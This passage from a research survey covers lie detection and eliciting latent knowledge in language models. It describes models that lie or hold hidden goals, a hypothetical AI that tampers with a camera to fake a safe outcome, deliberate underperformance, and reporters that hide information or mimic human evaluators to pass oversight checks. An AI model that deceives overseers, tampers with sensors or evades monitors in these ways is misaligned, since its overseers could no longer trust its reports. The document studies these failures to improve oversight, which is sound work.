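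They then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary prompted lies. The Apollo probe is trained on honest and deceptive completions of factual statements. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's answer to a question about whether it has just lied. The Unrelated Questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 irrelevant follow-up questions. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.

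| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still scored many lies above honest answers in the trained models, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary conversations, failed almost completely. A judge model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though it had an advantage because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible there. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

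The 13 models still don't provide the decisive comparison between truth and belief. Most of their hidden beliefs are about their own behaviour and are true. For example, the model that thinks it underperforms in maths really does. The gender models come closer, because nothing in the conversation supports their assumption. If a model assumes the user is female, a belief probe should give "The user is female" a high value whatever the user's actual gender. But Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors recognise a lie, and a detector could miss the lie even if another probe could read the belief.

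The method is also circular, as the paper acknowledges, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only beliefs that some method can uncover, and the beliefs that matter most for safety may be harder to find.

### Misconceptions and confident mistakes

Models also acquire false beliefs that experimenters did not plant, and these avoid the artefacts of synthetic documents. However, tests on them usually score answers against the truth rather than against what the model believes. *MechELK* (2026), a framework for extracting hidden knowledge from Llama-3 and Mistral models, does this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models trained on human text tend to repeat falsehoods. An extracted answer that accurately reports a model's misconception therefore counts as an error, as it does in the CommonClaim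 results of Laurito and colleagues.

Reporting only overall accuracy hides whether a probe tracks the model's beliefs or the truth. Suppose a model is confidently wrong on 40 of 100 questions. A perfect belief probe agrees with the truth on the other 60 and scores 60%. A truth probe that makes mistakes at random 40% of the time gets the same score. But on the 40 questions the model gets wrong, the belief probe never agrees with the truth, while the truth probe does so about 24 times. Researchers could tell the two apart just by reporting accuracy on those questions separately.

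The "deception" cases of Liu and colleagues come close to being cases of false belief, but the only evidence for the model's belief was a single output probability. The evidence would be stronger if the model repeated the mistake across different wordings and relied on it in other tasks, as Slocum and colleagues required of the cake model.

Popular misconceptions also make it hard to tell whether a probe tracks belief or plausibility, because a claim that many web pages repeat is both likely text and a likely belief. Misconceptions that the model has learned to reject would help to separate the two. If a model consistently denies that people use only 10% of their brains, and a probe still rates the claim as true, the probe is tracking how common the claim is. The reverse test would use a mistake that the model holds firmly but that rarely appears in text, which a probe that tracks belief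 should rate as true. Neither the implanted-fact experiments nor the role-play study made this comparison, and both used supervised probes, so how CCS and its successors behave on a well-verified false belief remains largely untested.

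## What does the problem of eliciting latent knowledge ask for?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They want something closer to the model's beliefs than to knowledge in the strict sense, and they want its credences where it is uncertain.

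### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it. Its core is a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate some of these forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for the actions whose forecast video has the highest predicted rating.

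The search depends only on how the video looks, so a plan that stops the thief can get the same rating as one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People can't always tell them apart by reading the plans, which may be too complicated to follow. Extra cameras help only until a plan fakes their video too.

Christiano and colleagues want to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there, so they add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. A reporter is like a probe, except that it answers in ordinary language and may be much more complicated than a linear classifier. The obvious way to train it is on situations that people fully understand, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in situations they don't.

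### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities for each variable's values given the variables it depends on. The variables might include whether the diamond is in the room and the voltage on a wire. The predictor uses the footage and the planned actions to calculate probabilities for everything else, including the future video. They suppose that people reason with a different Bayes net.

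The problem asks for a reporter called the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is. The translator searches those points for a diamond and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

The concern is a reporter called the *human simulator*, which takes only the footage, the actions and the forecast video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. It therefore tells people what they would believe anyway, rather than what they should believe, as the translator does.

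Both reporters give the right answers in situations that people understand, so they get the same training score. They disagree about a plan whose tampering nobody could spot, where the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the training labels contain mistakes, the simulator even scores better, because it copies the mistakes. (The quirky models, with their trained errors for "Bob", were an attempt to study a similar contrast in real networks.)

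Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the translator, including one on complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so this penalty might favour the translator when the predictor is small. But the translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the simulator doesn't, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator.

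Another penalty applies when the reporter gives inconsistent answers across related situations, which is closer to what unsupervised probes use. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that some dishonest reporter could always pass such checks, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. The theorems about arbitrary features support a similar conclusion for the CCS loss.

### What the reporter has to convey

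*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires that a solution never give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer. This rules out withholding what the model knows, but it doesn't require every answer to be true. The solution must also run about as fast as the original model and do that model's original task about as well.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of "knows" and leave the final decision to human judgement. They do list features that together make a convincing case that a model knew better than it reported:

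- The question is about something definite in the outside world, and the two answers are very different.
- The fact in question has observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model understands how people talk about it.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that correlation helps the model do its task.
- On this occasion, the model's output does much better than it would have done if the reported answer had been right.

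The third item resembles Harding's conditions of information and use. Together, the items come close to describing strict knowledge. But they are features of clear failures, and Christiano and colleagues stress that they are not necessary conditions for knowledge.

The reporter should also convey the predictor's false beliefs, as one training scheme in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" shows. In that scheme, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Sometimes the operator's trick also fools the predictor. The direct translator then gives the wrong answer and is penalized, even though it is the reporter the scheme is meant to produce. If a predictor believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, its direct translator would name Sydney. A reporter limited to strict knowledge would have to leave that belief out. Examining the predictor wouldn't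 always show that the belief was false, because a firm false belief can look the same inside the predictor as a firm true one.

For uncertainty, the clearest example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid. People see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. When someone asks how likely it is that such an object will be at a certain place and time, the translator looks for the matching pattern of cells in each history $h$ and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it:

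$$\text{answer} = \sum_{h \text{ contains the pattern}} P_{\text{predictor}}(h)$$

If two histories contain the pattern and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the answer is 0.3, which is the predictor's credence expressed in a human concept.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a design in which the predictor samples one possible world at a time and the reporter answers questions about that world. Each answer can then be yes or no, and the share of yes answers over many samples gives the probability. If 300 of 1,000 sampled worlds involve tampering, the credence in tampering is 0.3. A reporter that can only answer yes or no can therefore convey credences if it reads samples. A probe on an ordinary language model usually doesn't read samples, because the same text produces the same activation each time.

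### Only straightforward questions

The report deals only with *narrow* elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. One such question is whether the diamond is in the room. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the model to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

Narrow elicitation allows the reporter to leave out some of what the model believes. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks him for a random number. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no better account of why he chose 7. If Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, however, people would explain his answer by saying that he remembers it. If a machine has replaced his memory and produces the answer, reporting that he learned it in school would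 be clearly wrong. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary causes that people have in mind from any others, but it needn't describe the others.

A solution to a more ambitious version of the problem would also reveal whether someone had subtly manipulated our opinions, or how good a plan's consequences would be. Christiano and colleagues think we may be able to do without this, because if AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can answer the harder questions later. In his talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano similarly argues that success in straightforward cases alone would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. This claim about how much safety requires depends on further assumptions about how people would use the answers.

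### Why belief could be enough to expose tampering

A belief can be false, so it may seem strange to rely on a system's beliefs to find out whether it will tamper with a camera. The report's reasoning can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. The search chooses a plan because the predictor forecasts a good-looking video.
2. If the plan works by tampering, the forecast shows a diamond because of the tampering.
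3. The tampering must therefore be represented somewhere in the computation that produced the forecast.
4. A reporter that faithfully translates this computation will reveal it.

The argument requires only that the belief be part of the reason the plan was attractive, whether or not the belief is true. Christiano and colleagues add that video from a broken or hijacked camera could show almost anything, so it looks normal only if someone has worked to make it so. If the predictor can forecast the result of that work, it probably represents some of what the work involves.

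The third step is the least secure. A predictor might have learned that a certain pattern of commands usually precedes footage of a diamond, without representing what the commands do to the camera. That association could be enough for familiar plans, but it is less likely to be enough for a long and novel plan, where the predictor has to work out what happens along the way. The argument is therefore strongest for elaborate plans, which people would find hardest to check.

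Suppose the predictor wrongly expects a plan to blind the camera. A probe for categorical belief would report tampering, while a perfect probe for world truth would report none. The belief probe gives the more useful warning, because the search selected the plan for its expected effect on the camera. Labelling such cases by what happened would train a probe to ignore failed attempts.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the predictor wrongly expects the diamond to be safe, a perfect belief probe will report that it is safe. Searching through many plans makes this mistake more likely to matter. Suppose that none of 1,000 plans would protect the diamond, and the predictor is right about 999 of them but wrongly expects one to succeed. The search will choose that one, and reading the predictor's belief accurately can't correct the error. So the argument covers tampering that the predictor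 foresees, but not harm that it fails to foresee.

**The system gives tampering a credence of 0.3.** A true-or-false probe with a threshold of 0.5 outputs "no tampering", but if the predictor is calibrated, about three in ten such plans will involve tampering. The search also cannot use the probe to favor a plan with a credence of 0.01 over one with 0.49, because the probe's output is the same for both.

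For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters and treating an action as a problem if any of them reports tampering. This is a good safeguard when some reporters are human simulators. It doesn't help when the predictor has a credence of 0.3 in tampering, because reporters that all correctly convey the same categorical belief will all answer "no". A lower alarm threshold, such as 0.05, would help, but only if the probe outputs credences. The official success condition doesn't clearly cover this case either, since a predictor with a credence of 0.3 doesn't *know* that there will be tampering.

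A reporter that gives probabilities isn't necessarily reporting the predictor's credences, though. In another of the report's examples, a harmless-looking step in a plan makes tampering much more likely. The predictor understands this and gives tampering a 49% chance and the vault a 1% chance of really stopping the thief, so the diamond has about a 50% chance of looking safe. People notice the step but don't understand it, and would have given tampering only a 1% chance. If they then see a video of a safe diamond, they think it equally likely that someone tampered and that the vault stopped the thief. A reporter that gives people's credence in tampering would therefore give 50%, while one that gives the predictor's would give about 98%.

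| Reporter | Tampering | Vault stops the thief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% |

Both rows are coherent, but they differ in how the two events are related. The events are independent in the translator's answers but hardly ever occur together in the simulator's, because either one is enough to explain the video. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising this kind of correlation, which would favour the translator in this example. They also describe how a dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to avoid the penalty.

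**The system's concepts do not map onto ours.** *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the Game of Life example, the predictor has no variable for the diagonal object. Its credence that the object is present exists only in the sense that someone could calculate it from the histories. For a large object, the translator has to specify a long pattern of cells, and the translator can become more complicated than a simulator that models only how such objects behave. A linear probe might then find the human opinion more easily than the predictor's credence.

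Christiano and colleagues note that the problem also arises for researchers who look inside networks. If a single neuron stood for the diamond's presence, researchers could read it directly, but they would still have to rule out that it stood for people *thinking* the diamond was there. In harder cases, translating the network's activity into human concepts could be so complicated that the translation itself creates the concept the researchers are looking for.

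A true-or-false answer can also fail because the question relies on a faulty concept. In the report's example, an AI explains flu by viruses while people explain it by miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to confirm that there was miasma, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word to describe. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, they would want it to deny that there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues consider the miasma example too unclear to count against a proposed solution. A probe that reports only true or false can't show that the concept is faulty. An output of 0.5 wouldn't show this either, because it would suggest that the AI is unsure of the facts, when it may not be.

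### A reporter that samples a possible world

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. ARC had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, and one of them is especially relevant to unsupervised probes.

Several proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. Two plans might lead to identical forecast videos even though the diamond is safe under one and stolen under the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both plans because the videos are identical. The translator gives different answers, so rewarding variation should favour it.

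ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a starting value for generating random choices. The reporter selects a world consistent with the video and answers every question as if that world were real. If a person watching the video would give tampering a credence of 0.5, this reporter answers "tampered" for about half of the internal states and "not tampered" for the rest. Its answers vary, but they can't be used to identify which plans involve tampering.

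This reporter would pass every test of logical consistency on each video, including tests of "and", "or" and "not", because its answers describe a single possible world. It is also fully confident, so a probe that behaved this way would have a CCS loss of 0. Yet its answers are neither the truth nor anybody's beliefs, since they may conflict with the predictor's beliefs and the person would be undecided. A linear probe probably couldn't carry out the sampling, but adding more consistency checks wouldn't exclude such a reporter.

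Other proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to another AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. Entrants tried to prevent this by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information by choosing which possible world to describe. It could encode the information in its answers to questions that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

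The video also doesn't settle whether tampering is taking place, so the reporter could use that question in the same code. Its answer about tampering would then help the other AI but wouldn't be the predictor's opinion. ARC acknowledges that this may be too difficult to compute in practice, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this stronger counterexample defeats.

### Burns's plan to list the truth-like features

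ARC wants a method that works however training shapes a model. Burns, the first author of the paper that introduced CCS, set himself a less demanding problem in 2022. He wanted to find out what a future superhuman model thinks is true, and he was willing to rely on how neural networks tend to represent things and assume that the model doesn't try to obscure its representations.

Burns suspected that the models of 2022 might represent only roughly what a human would say is true. He therefore doesn't claim that CCS had separated a model's own beliefs from human opinion. A superhuman model trained on human text would, he expects, represent both, and a method like CCS might find the wrong one. His plan depends on four hypotheses:

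1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find them all, for instance by finding one and then searching for others that have a low loss but are not correlated with it.
3. One of the features is what the model itself believes.
4. A small amount of extra information is enough to pick that feature out.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so one bit is enough to pick between two features and ten bits are enough to pick among 1,024. Burns expects to need between one and three bits, but thinks the problem would be mostly solved even if it took ten.

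He also suggests where a bit might come from. On questions too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should be close to 0.5, while the feature for the model's belief should be close to 0 or 1. This would work if the model's credences on those questions are near 0 or 1. If they are near 0.5, both features will be too, and a confident feature could represent the opinion of an imagined expert. CCS is also a poor tool for this comparison, since its loss favours extreme outputs.

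Burns proposes a different test for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say. He supposes that the imagined AI has to keep track of when it is lying. If so, the representations behind the lies should make it easier to predict where the two features disagree than the representations behind the honest answers would. This is only a sketch, and it assumes that researchers already have both features.

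A search for uncorrelated features could miss either the model's beliefs or human opinion, the two most important features to find, because they can be strongly correlated with each other. If they agree on 90 of 100 questions, and each labels half of the questions true, their correlation is 0.8. Researchers could reduce the problem by searching on questions where they expect the model and people to disagree, but they have few reliable answers to those questions.

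Farquhar and colleagues' point about simulated opinions challenges the first hypothesis, since a model may represent many people's beliefs, each as consistent as its own. Burns, who anticipated part of this objection, thinks a model has little reason to track what Bill Gates would believe about a random question unless the prompt mentions him. The experiments with Alice fit that view, since her opinion interfered only when the prompt introduced her. But ordinary text often mentions people and their views, so the relevant list may depend on the context and have to be remade for each one.

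Another researcher, commenting on Burns's plan, had offered a possible answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection before they published it. He argued that if a simple feature such as a linear direction represents the model's beliefs, then more elaborate features that only imitate truth shouldn't be a serious problem, and stricter consistency checks should exclude them. This argument is reasonable for the human simulator, which has to carry out a long calculation, but less convincing for simulated characters, because linear probes have decoded their beliefs too.

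The role-play experiments are more encouraging for the plan, because the direction for the characters' opinions was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. Researchers may therefore be able to find such features separately, even if there are many. They would still have to show which one is the model's own belief. The tests of how a model uses a feature seem better suited to that than a few extra consistency conditions.

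The commenter and Burns also disagreed about what their hopes depend on. The commenter thought the main question was how simply a model represents the truth, and that if the representation is simple enough, training with labels should find it too. Burns put the probability that a superhuman model will represent the truth of statements in a suitable way, perhaps after some adjustment, at 75–80%. The commenter put it above 50%, but saw no clear reason why a model would have a simple representation of things that humans don't understand. Both estimates are judgements about future models, and results on film reviews and capital cities do little to test them.

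### From knowledge to honest belief

Later descriptions of the problem refer more explicitly to belief. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, says the problem is that we have no sure way to understand the beliefs of the systems we train. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines ELK as designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI system "which honestly reports its beliefs". It distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, so an honest system can give a false answer if it is mistaken.

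A fact is latent for someone who can't observe it directly, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns facts that are latent for the people asking. For example, suppose a drone sends its operator both a camera feed and a cloud of points from a laser scanner. The AI receives the same data, but the operator can't interpret the points, so the AI may have much more accurate beliefs about the size and distance of objects.

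Friedl and colleagues represent the system's environment as a network of causes and effects. A question names a variable in the network, and an answer gives a value for it. For example, an AI weather reporter might receive measurements of temperature, rain and wind and have to give its best guess about whether the sun was shining. This definition is more precise than the 2021 one, but a best guess leaves out the degree of belief. A system with a credence of 0.3 that someone tampered with a camera would honestly answer "no".

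In the weather example, the developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't reward the system for being right about it. They can only reward answers that look right given their measurements. Suppose the thermometer is faulty in a way that the system can detect but the developers can't. An honest system might say it was cloudy, while a system that predicts the developers' evaluation would say it was sunny.

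Friedl and colleagues prove that a feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee that the system is honest, even if all the feedback is correct. Their reason is similar to the one Christiano and colleagues gave in 2021. During training, a system that predicts how people will evaluate its answers can behave exactly like an honest one, so such a strategy gives no grounds for preferring either.

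The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine activations, because two systems with the same behaviour can differ internally. But a human simulator also gets its answers from the predictor's activations, so examining them helps only if the method can distinguish the simulator from the direct translator.

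## When is the goal truth, credence or knowledge?

The right target for a probe depends on how people will use its output. A probe that is perfect for one use can mislead in another, even on the same model and statement.

| What the probe is for | What it should output |
| --- | --- |
| Catching lies | What the model believes about its own statement |
| Predicting what the model will do | The model's credence, including any overconfidence |
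| Deciding whether to accept a risk | The model's credence, corrected if it is unreliable |
| Answering a question that people cannot answer | The truth, which credence supplies only together with evidence of reliability |
| Deciding whether to rely on the model for further questions | Whether the model knows, or something close to it |

### Lies and honest mistakes

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system. For every statement $S$:

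$$\text{truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

$$\text{undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods. For example, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is being honest when it says so. Lie detection tests honesty, so it should not flag that statement as a lie.

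| The model says | Is it lying? | Perfect truth probe | Perfect belief probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sydney is the capital" | No, it is mistaken | flags the statement | clears it |
| "Canberra is the capital" | Yes, if it means to mislead | clears the statement | flags it |

As a lie detector, the truth probe is wrong both times.

The distinction between credence and truth matters when testing models for honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 1,500 propositions, asking about each first under pressure to state a falsehood, then several times neutrally. They treated consistent neutral answers as the model's belief. A model counted as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted that belief, and as inaccurate if the belief was false. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between training computation and accuracy was 0.87,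 but the correlation with honesty was −0.60. A test of accuracy alone would have favoured models trained with more computation, although they tended to lie more. These models are now old, and the correlations may be different for newer ones.

A lie can have the same wording as an honest statement. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which Llama 3.3 70B replied "I do not know the answer." Of these replies, 78 were lies, because the model had shown that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. To tell them apart, they computed a "knowledge direction" by writing the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then taking the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third.

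A probe for strict knowledge would miss some lies. If a model firmly believes a wrong answer and says "I do not know the answer", the sentence is true, because a false belief isn't knowledge, but the model is lying because it thinks it knows.

Some audits, though, need to test whether a model's statement is true rather than whether it is sincere. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on models that deny having hidden goals. In an "enterprise tier" setting, the probes caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. In a "free tier" setting, where training had kept the model close to its original behaviour, they caught 2% of the false denials. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, a lie detector is right to clear the denial, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal gets the wrong answer.

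Cooney and colleagues likewise think developers could probably train a model to have harmful goals it isn't aware of and so wouldn't report even if it were honest. They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit, even if it responds only to something correlated with lying. The strong hope, which unlike the weak one requires a probe that measures belief, is that a detector supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95% probability".

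Even a probe that perfectly detected whether a model believes its own sentence would miss some deception, because true sentences can mislead. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of a witness who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied truthfully that his company had once had one, without mentioning that he had also had personal accounts.

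Berger trained probes on plain true and false statements, then tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading answers and 23% of the honest ones. A perfect truth probe would have flagged only the lies. Training on short dialogues raised the rate for misleading answers to 74% and cut the rate for honest ones to 7%. This made the probe better at detecting deception but a worse measure of truth. Berger suggests looking for what the model represents about its listener's beliefs.

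### Deciding whether to accept a risk

Suppose an AI system assesses engineering plans and a supervisor decides which to approve. Approving a safe plan gains 1 unit, approving an unsafe plan loses 9, and rejecting a plan costs nothing. If a plan is safe with probability $p$, approving it is worth

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

on average, so the supervisor should approve only plans with a probability above 0.9.

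Suppose the system's credence that a plan is safe is 0.6. A true-or-false probe with a threshold of 0.5 outputs "safe", and the supervisor approves the plan. If the system is calibrated, 60 of 100 such plans will be safe and gain 60 units, while the other 40 will lose 360, for a net loss of 300. A credence probe outputs 0.6, which is below the 0.9 threshold, so the supervisor rejects all of them. A probe trained to be confident, as in contrast-consistent search, could turn the 0.6 into 0.99, and the supervisor would then approve the plans even after checking the threshold.

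A true-or-false probe with its threshold at 0.9 would also give the right decision here. But the right threshold depends on the stakes. It would be 0.99 if an unsafe plan lost 99 units, and 0.5 if the plan lost only 1. The best argument for making credence the target is that we can turn a credence into a yes-or-no answer at any threshold, so it can inform all of these decisions. A yes-or-no answer suits only the stakes that its threshold reflects, because we can't recover the credence from it.

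The supervisor also needs the credence to be reliable. Suppose the system assigns a 0.95 probability of being safe to each plan in a group, but only 70% of them are safe. Approving a plan then appears to gain 0.5 units on average but actually loses 2. A faithful credence probe reproduces this overconfidence, so the supervisor needs the corrected probability of 0.7, while someone predicting which plans the system itself would approve needs the uncorrected 0.95.

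Li and colleagues found incoherence in models' answers, and a different problem arises if a model's credences are also incoherent. If a model's credence that a plan is safe is 0.92 and its credence that the plan is not safe is 0.2, the first figure supports approval. The second implies a probability of 0.8 that the plan is safe, which supports rejection. A perfect probe would report both figures, and the supervisor would have to choose between them. Because the losses are so much larger than the gains, it would be prudent to approve the plan only if both figures support it.

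### From credence to truth

Someone who asks whether an untested compound is toxic wants the truth, and the model's opinion matters only as evidence of it. Friedl and colleagues note that an honest answer is true if the value the system considers most likely is the correct one, even if the system isn't certain. For this to happen other than by accident, the system needs enough information and a sufficiently accurate model of the world to use it. Reading the system's belief, however accurately, doesn't show that either condition holds. So getting from credence to truth takes two steps:

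1. Read the model's credence in the statement.
2. Estimate how often statements of that kind are true when the model gives them that credence.

Suppose a model's credence that a new compound is toxic is 0.9. Researchers look up 200 similar compounds to which the model assigned a credence of about 0.9 before anyone tested them, and find that 150 were toxic. The best estimate of the probability that the new compound is toxic is then 75%, with a sampling error of about plus or minus six percentage points.

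A probe trained on labels takes both steps at once and might output 0.75 directly. This is efficient as long as new questions resemble the labelled ones. When they don't, researchers can't tell whether the probe has stopped reading the model correctly or the model has become less reliable. Keeping the steps separate lets researchers check each one. For example, they can test whether the model uses the feature when it makes decisions, and record how often the model's opinions turn out to be right.

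The second step is weakest where people can't check the answers, because estimating reliability requires questions with known answers. Those questions are rarely a random sample because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, labelled sets have to leave out debatable statements. The answers to established questions may also have appeared in the model's training text, whereas the model has to infer the answer for a compound that nobody has tested.

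Suppose half the compounds of interest resemble the tested ones, and 75% of those given 0.9 are toxic. The other half belong to an unfamiliar chemical family, where the rate is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 37.5% to 87.5%. Testing more compounds from the familiar half would make the 75% estimate more precise but would hardly narrow that range.

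Some other sources of evidence can partly replace labels:

Researchers can record a model's credences about future events and later check them against what happens. The model cannot have read the answers, so this tests its judgement and not only its memory. But the results take time, and developers may have replaced the model before they arrive. The method also favours events that have clear outcomes within months or a few years, and a good record on elections may be weak evidence of good judgement about toxicity.

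A computer can check a formal proof line by line, even if the proof is too long for people to follow. Researchers could record a model's credence in a mathematical claim before anyone has proved or refuted it, then compare that credence with the eventual answer. That answer would be nearly certain, provided the formal statement matches the claim people meant. However, the test covers only claims that someone settles, which are likely to be easier than those that stay open. Most questions about chemistry or politics also have no formal proof.

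Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. But models often learn from the same text. If both make the same error on 15% of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 5%, they agree on 90% of questions and are both right on 75%. When they agree, they are then right only 83% of the time. Without labels, researchers can't tell whether an answer the models share is right or wrong.

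Each of these is evidence about a different type of question from the chemist's. Together they give more confidence than any one alone, particularly if the model is similarly reliable on forecasts, proofs and ordinary facts, but the chemist still has to assume that the result extends to the untested compound.

### What knowledge adds

According to the traditional analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, someone knows a statement if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. A belief can meet all three conditions by luck, as in the example of the hidden sheep. John Turri describes how to construct such cases by starting with a justified false belief and deducing something true from it.

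Suppose many normally reliable web pages state that a museum's director was born in Lisbon, and a model infers that she was born in Portugal. She was actually born in Porto. The model has good grounds for its conclusion, but the conclusion is true only because Porto is also in Portugal.

Many philosophers therefore add a condition that excludes luck. One proposal is that the belief must be "safe", meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*). No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

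| Condition | Could a probe see it? |
| --- | --- |
| Belief | Yes, if the model has beliefs |
| Justification | In part. Activations might show what the model relied on, but not whether its sources were reliable |
| Truth | No. It depends on the world |
| Absence of luck | Mostly no. It depends on how the belief is connected to the facts |

A model could read exactly the same pages, which say that a director was born in Lisbon, in three possible worlds. She was born in Lisbon in the first, Porto in the second and Madrid in the third. The model's activations are identical, so any probe gives "She was born in Portugal" the same value in all three. But the model knows the statement in the first world, is right by luck in the second and is wrong in the third. No probe can therefore measure knowledge or truth perfectly in every possible case. A probe can still do well in practice if the model's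 sources are usually accurate.

### How language-model researchers define knowledge

Researchers have mostly looked for definitions they can test. Fierro and colleagues proposed ways to apply five philosophical definitions to language models:

- A model knows a true statement if it believes it, also believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it.
- A model knows a true statement if it believes it with some justification, such as a sound explanation or a source in its training data.
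- Knowledge is a basic concept that can't be broken down into belief and other conditions. For a model, it would mean that the statement is in its "knowledge bank".
- A model knows a true statement if it believes it only because it is aiming at the truth. This is the "intellectual virtue" definition.
- A model knows a statement if believing it leads to correct and relevant predictions.

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on which of these definitions is used. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Because of this contradiction, the model doesn't meet the first definition. It meets the second because it correctly explained, step by step, why platypuses are mammals. It also meets the last, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right in most cases.

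Their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, also found disagreement. Asked whether the language models of the time knew anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Most of both groups agreed with the intellectual virtue definition (62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists), but it is one of the hardest to test because researchers would have to show why the model came to its belief.

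*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical definition of a model's knowledge, since there was no settled one. For each question, it pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and measures the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If a question has one correct answer, and it scores higher than three of four incorrect ones, the model's knowledge of that question is 0.75. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe.

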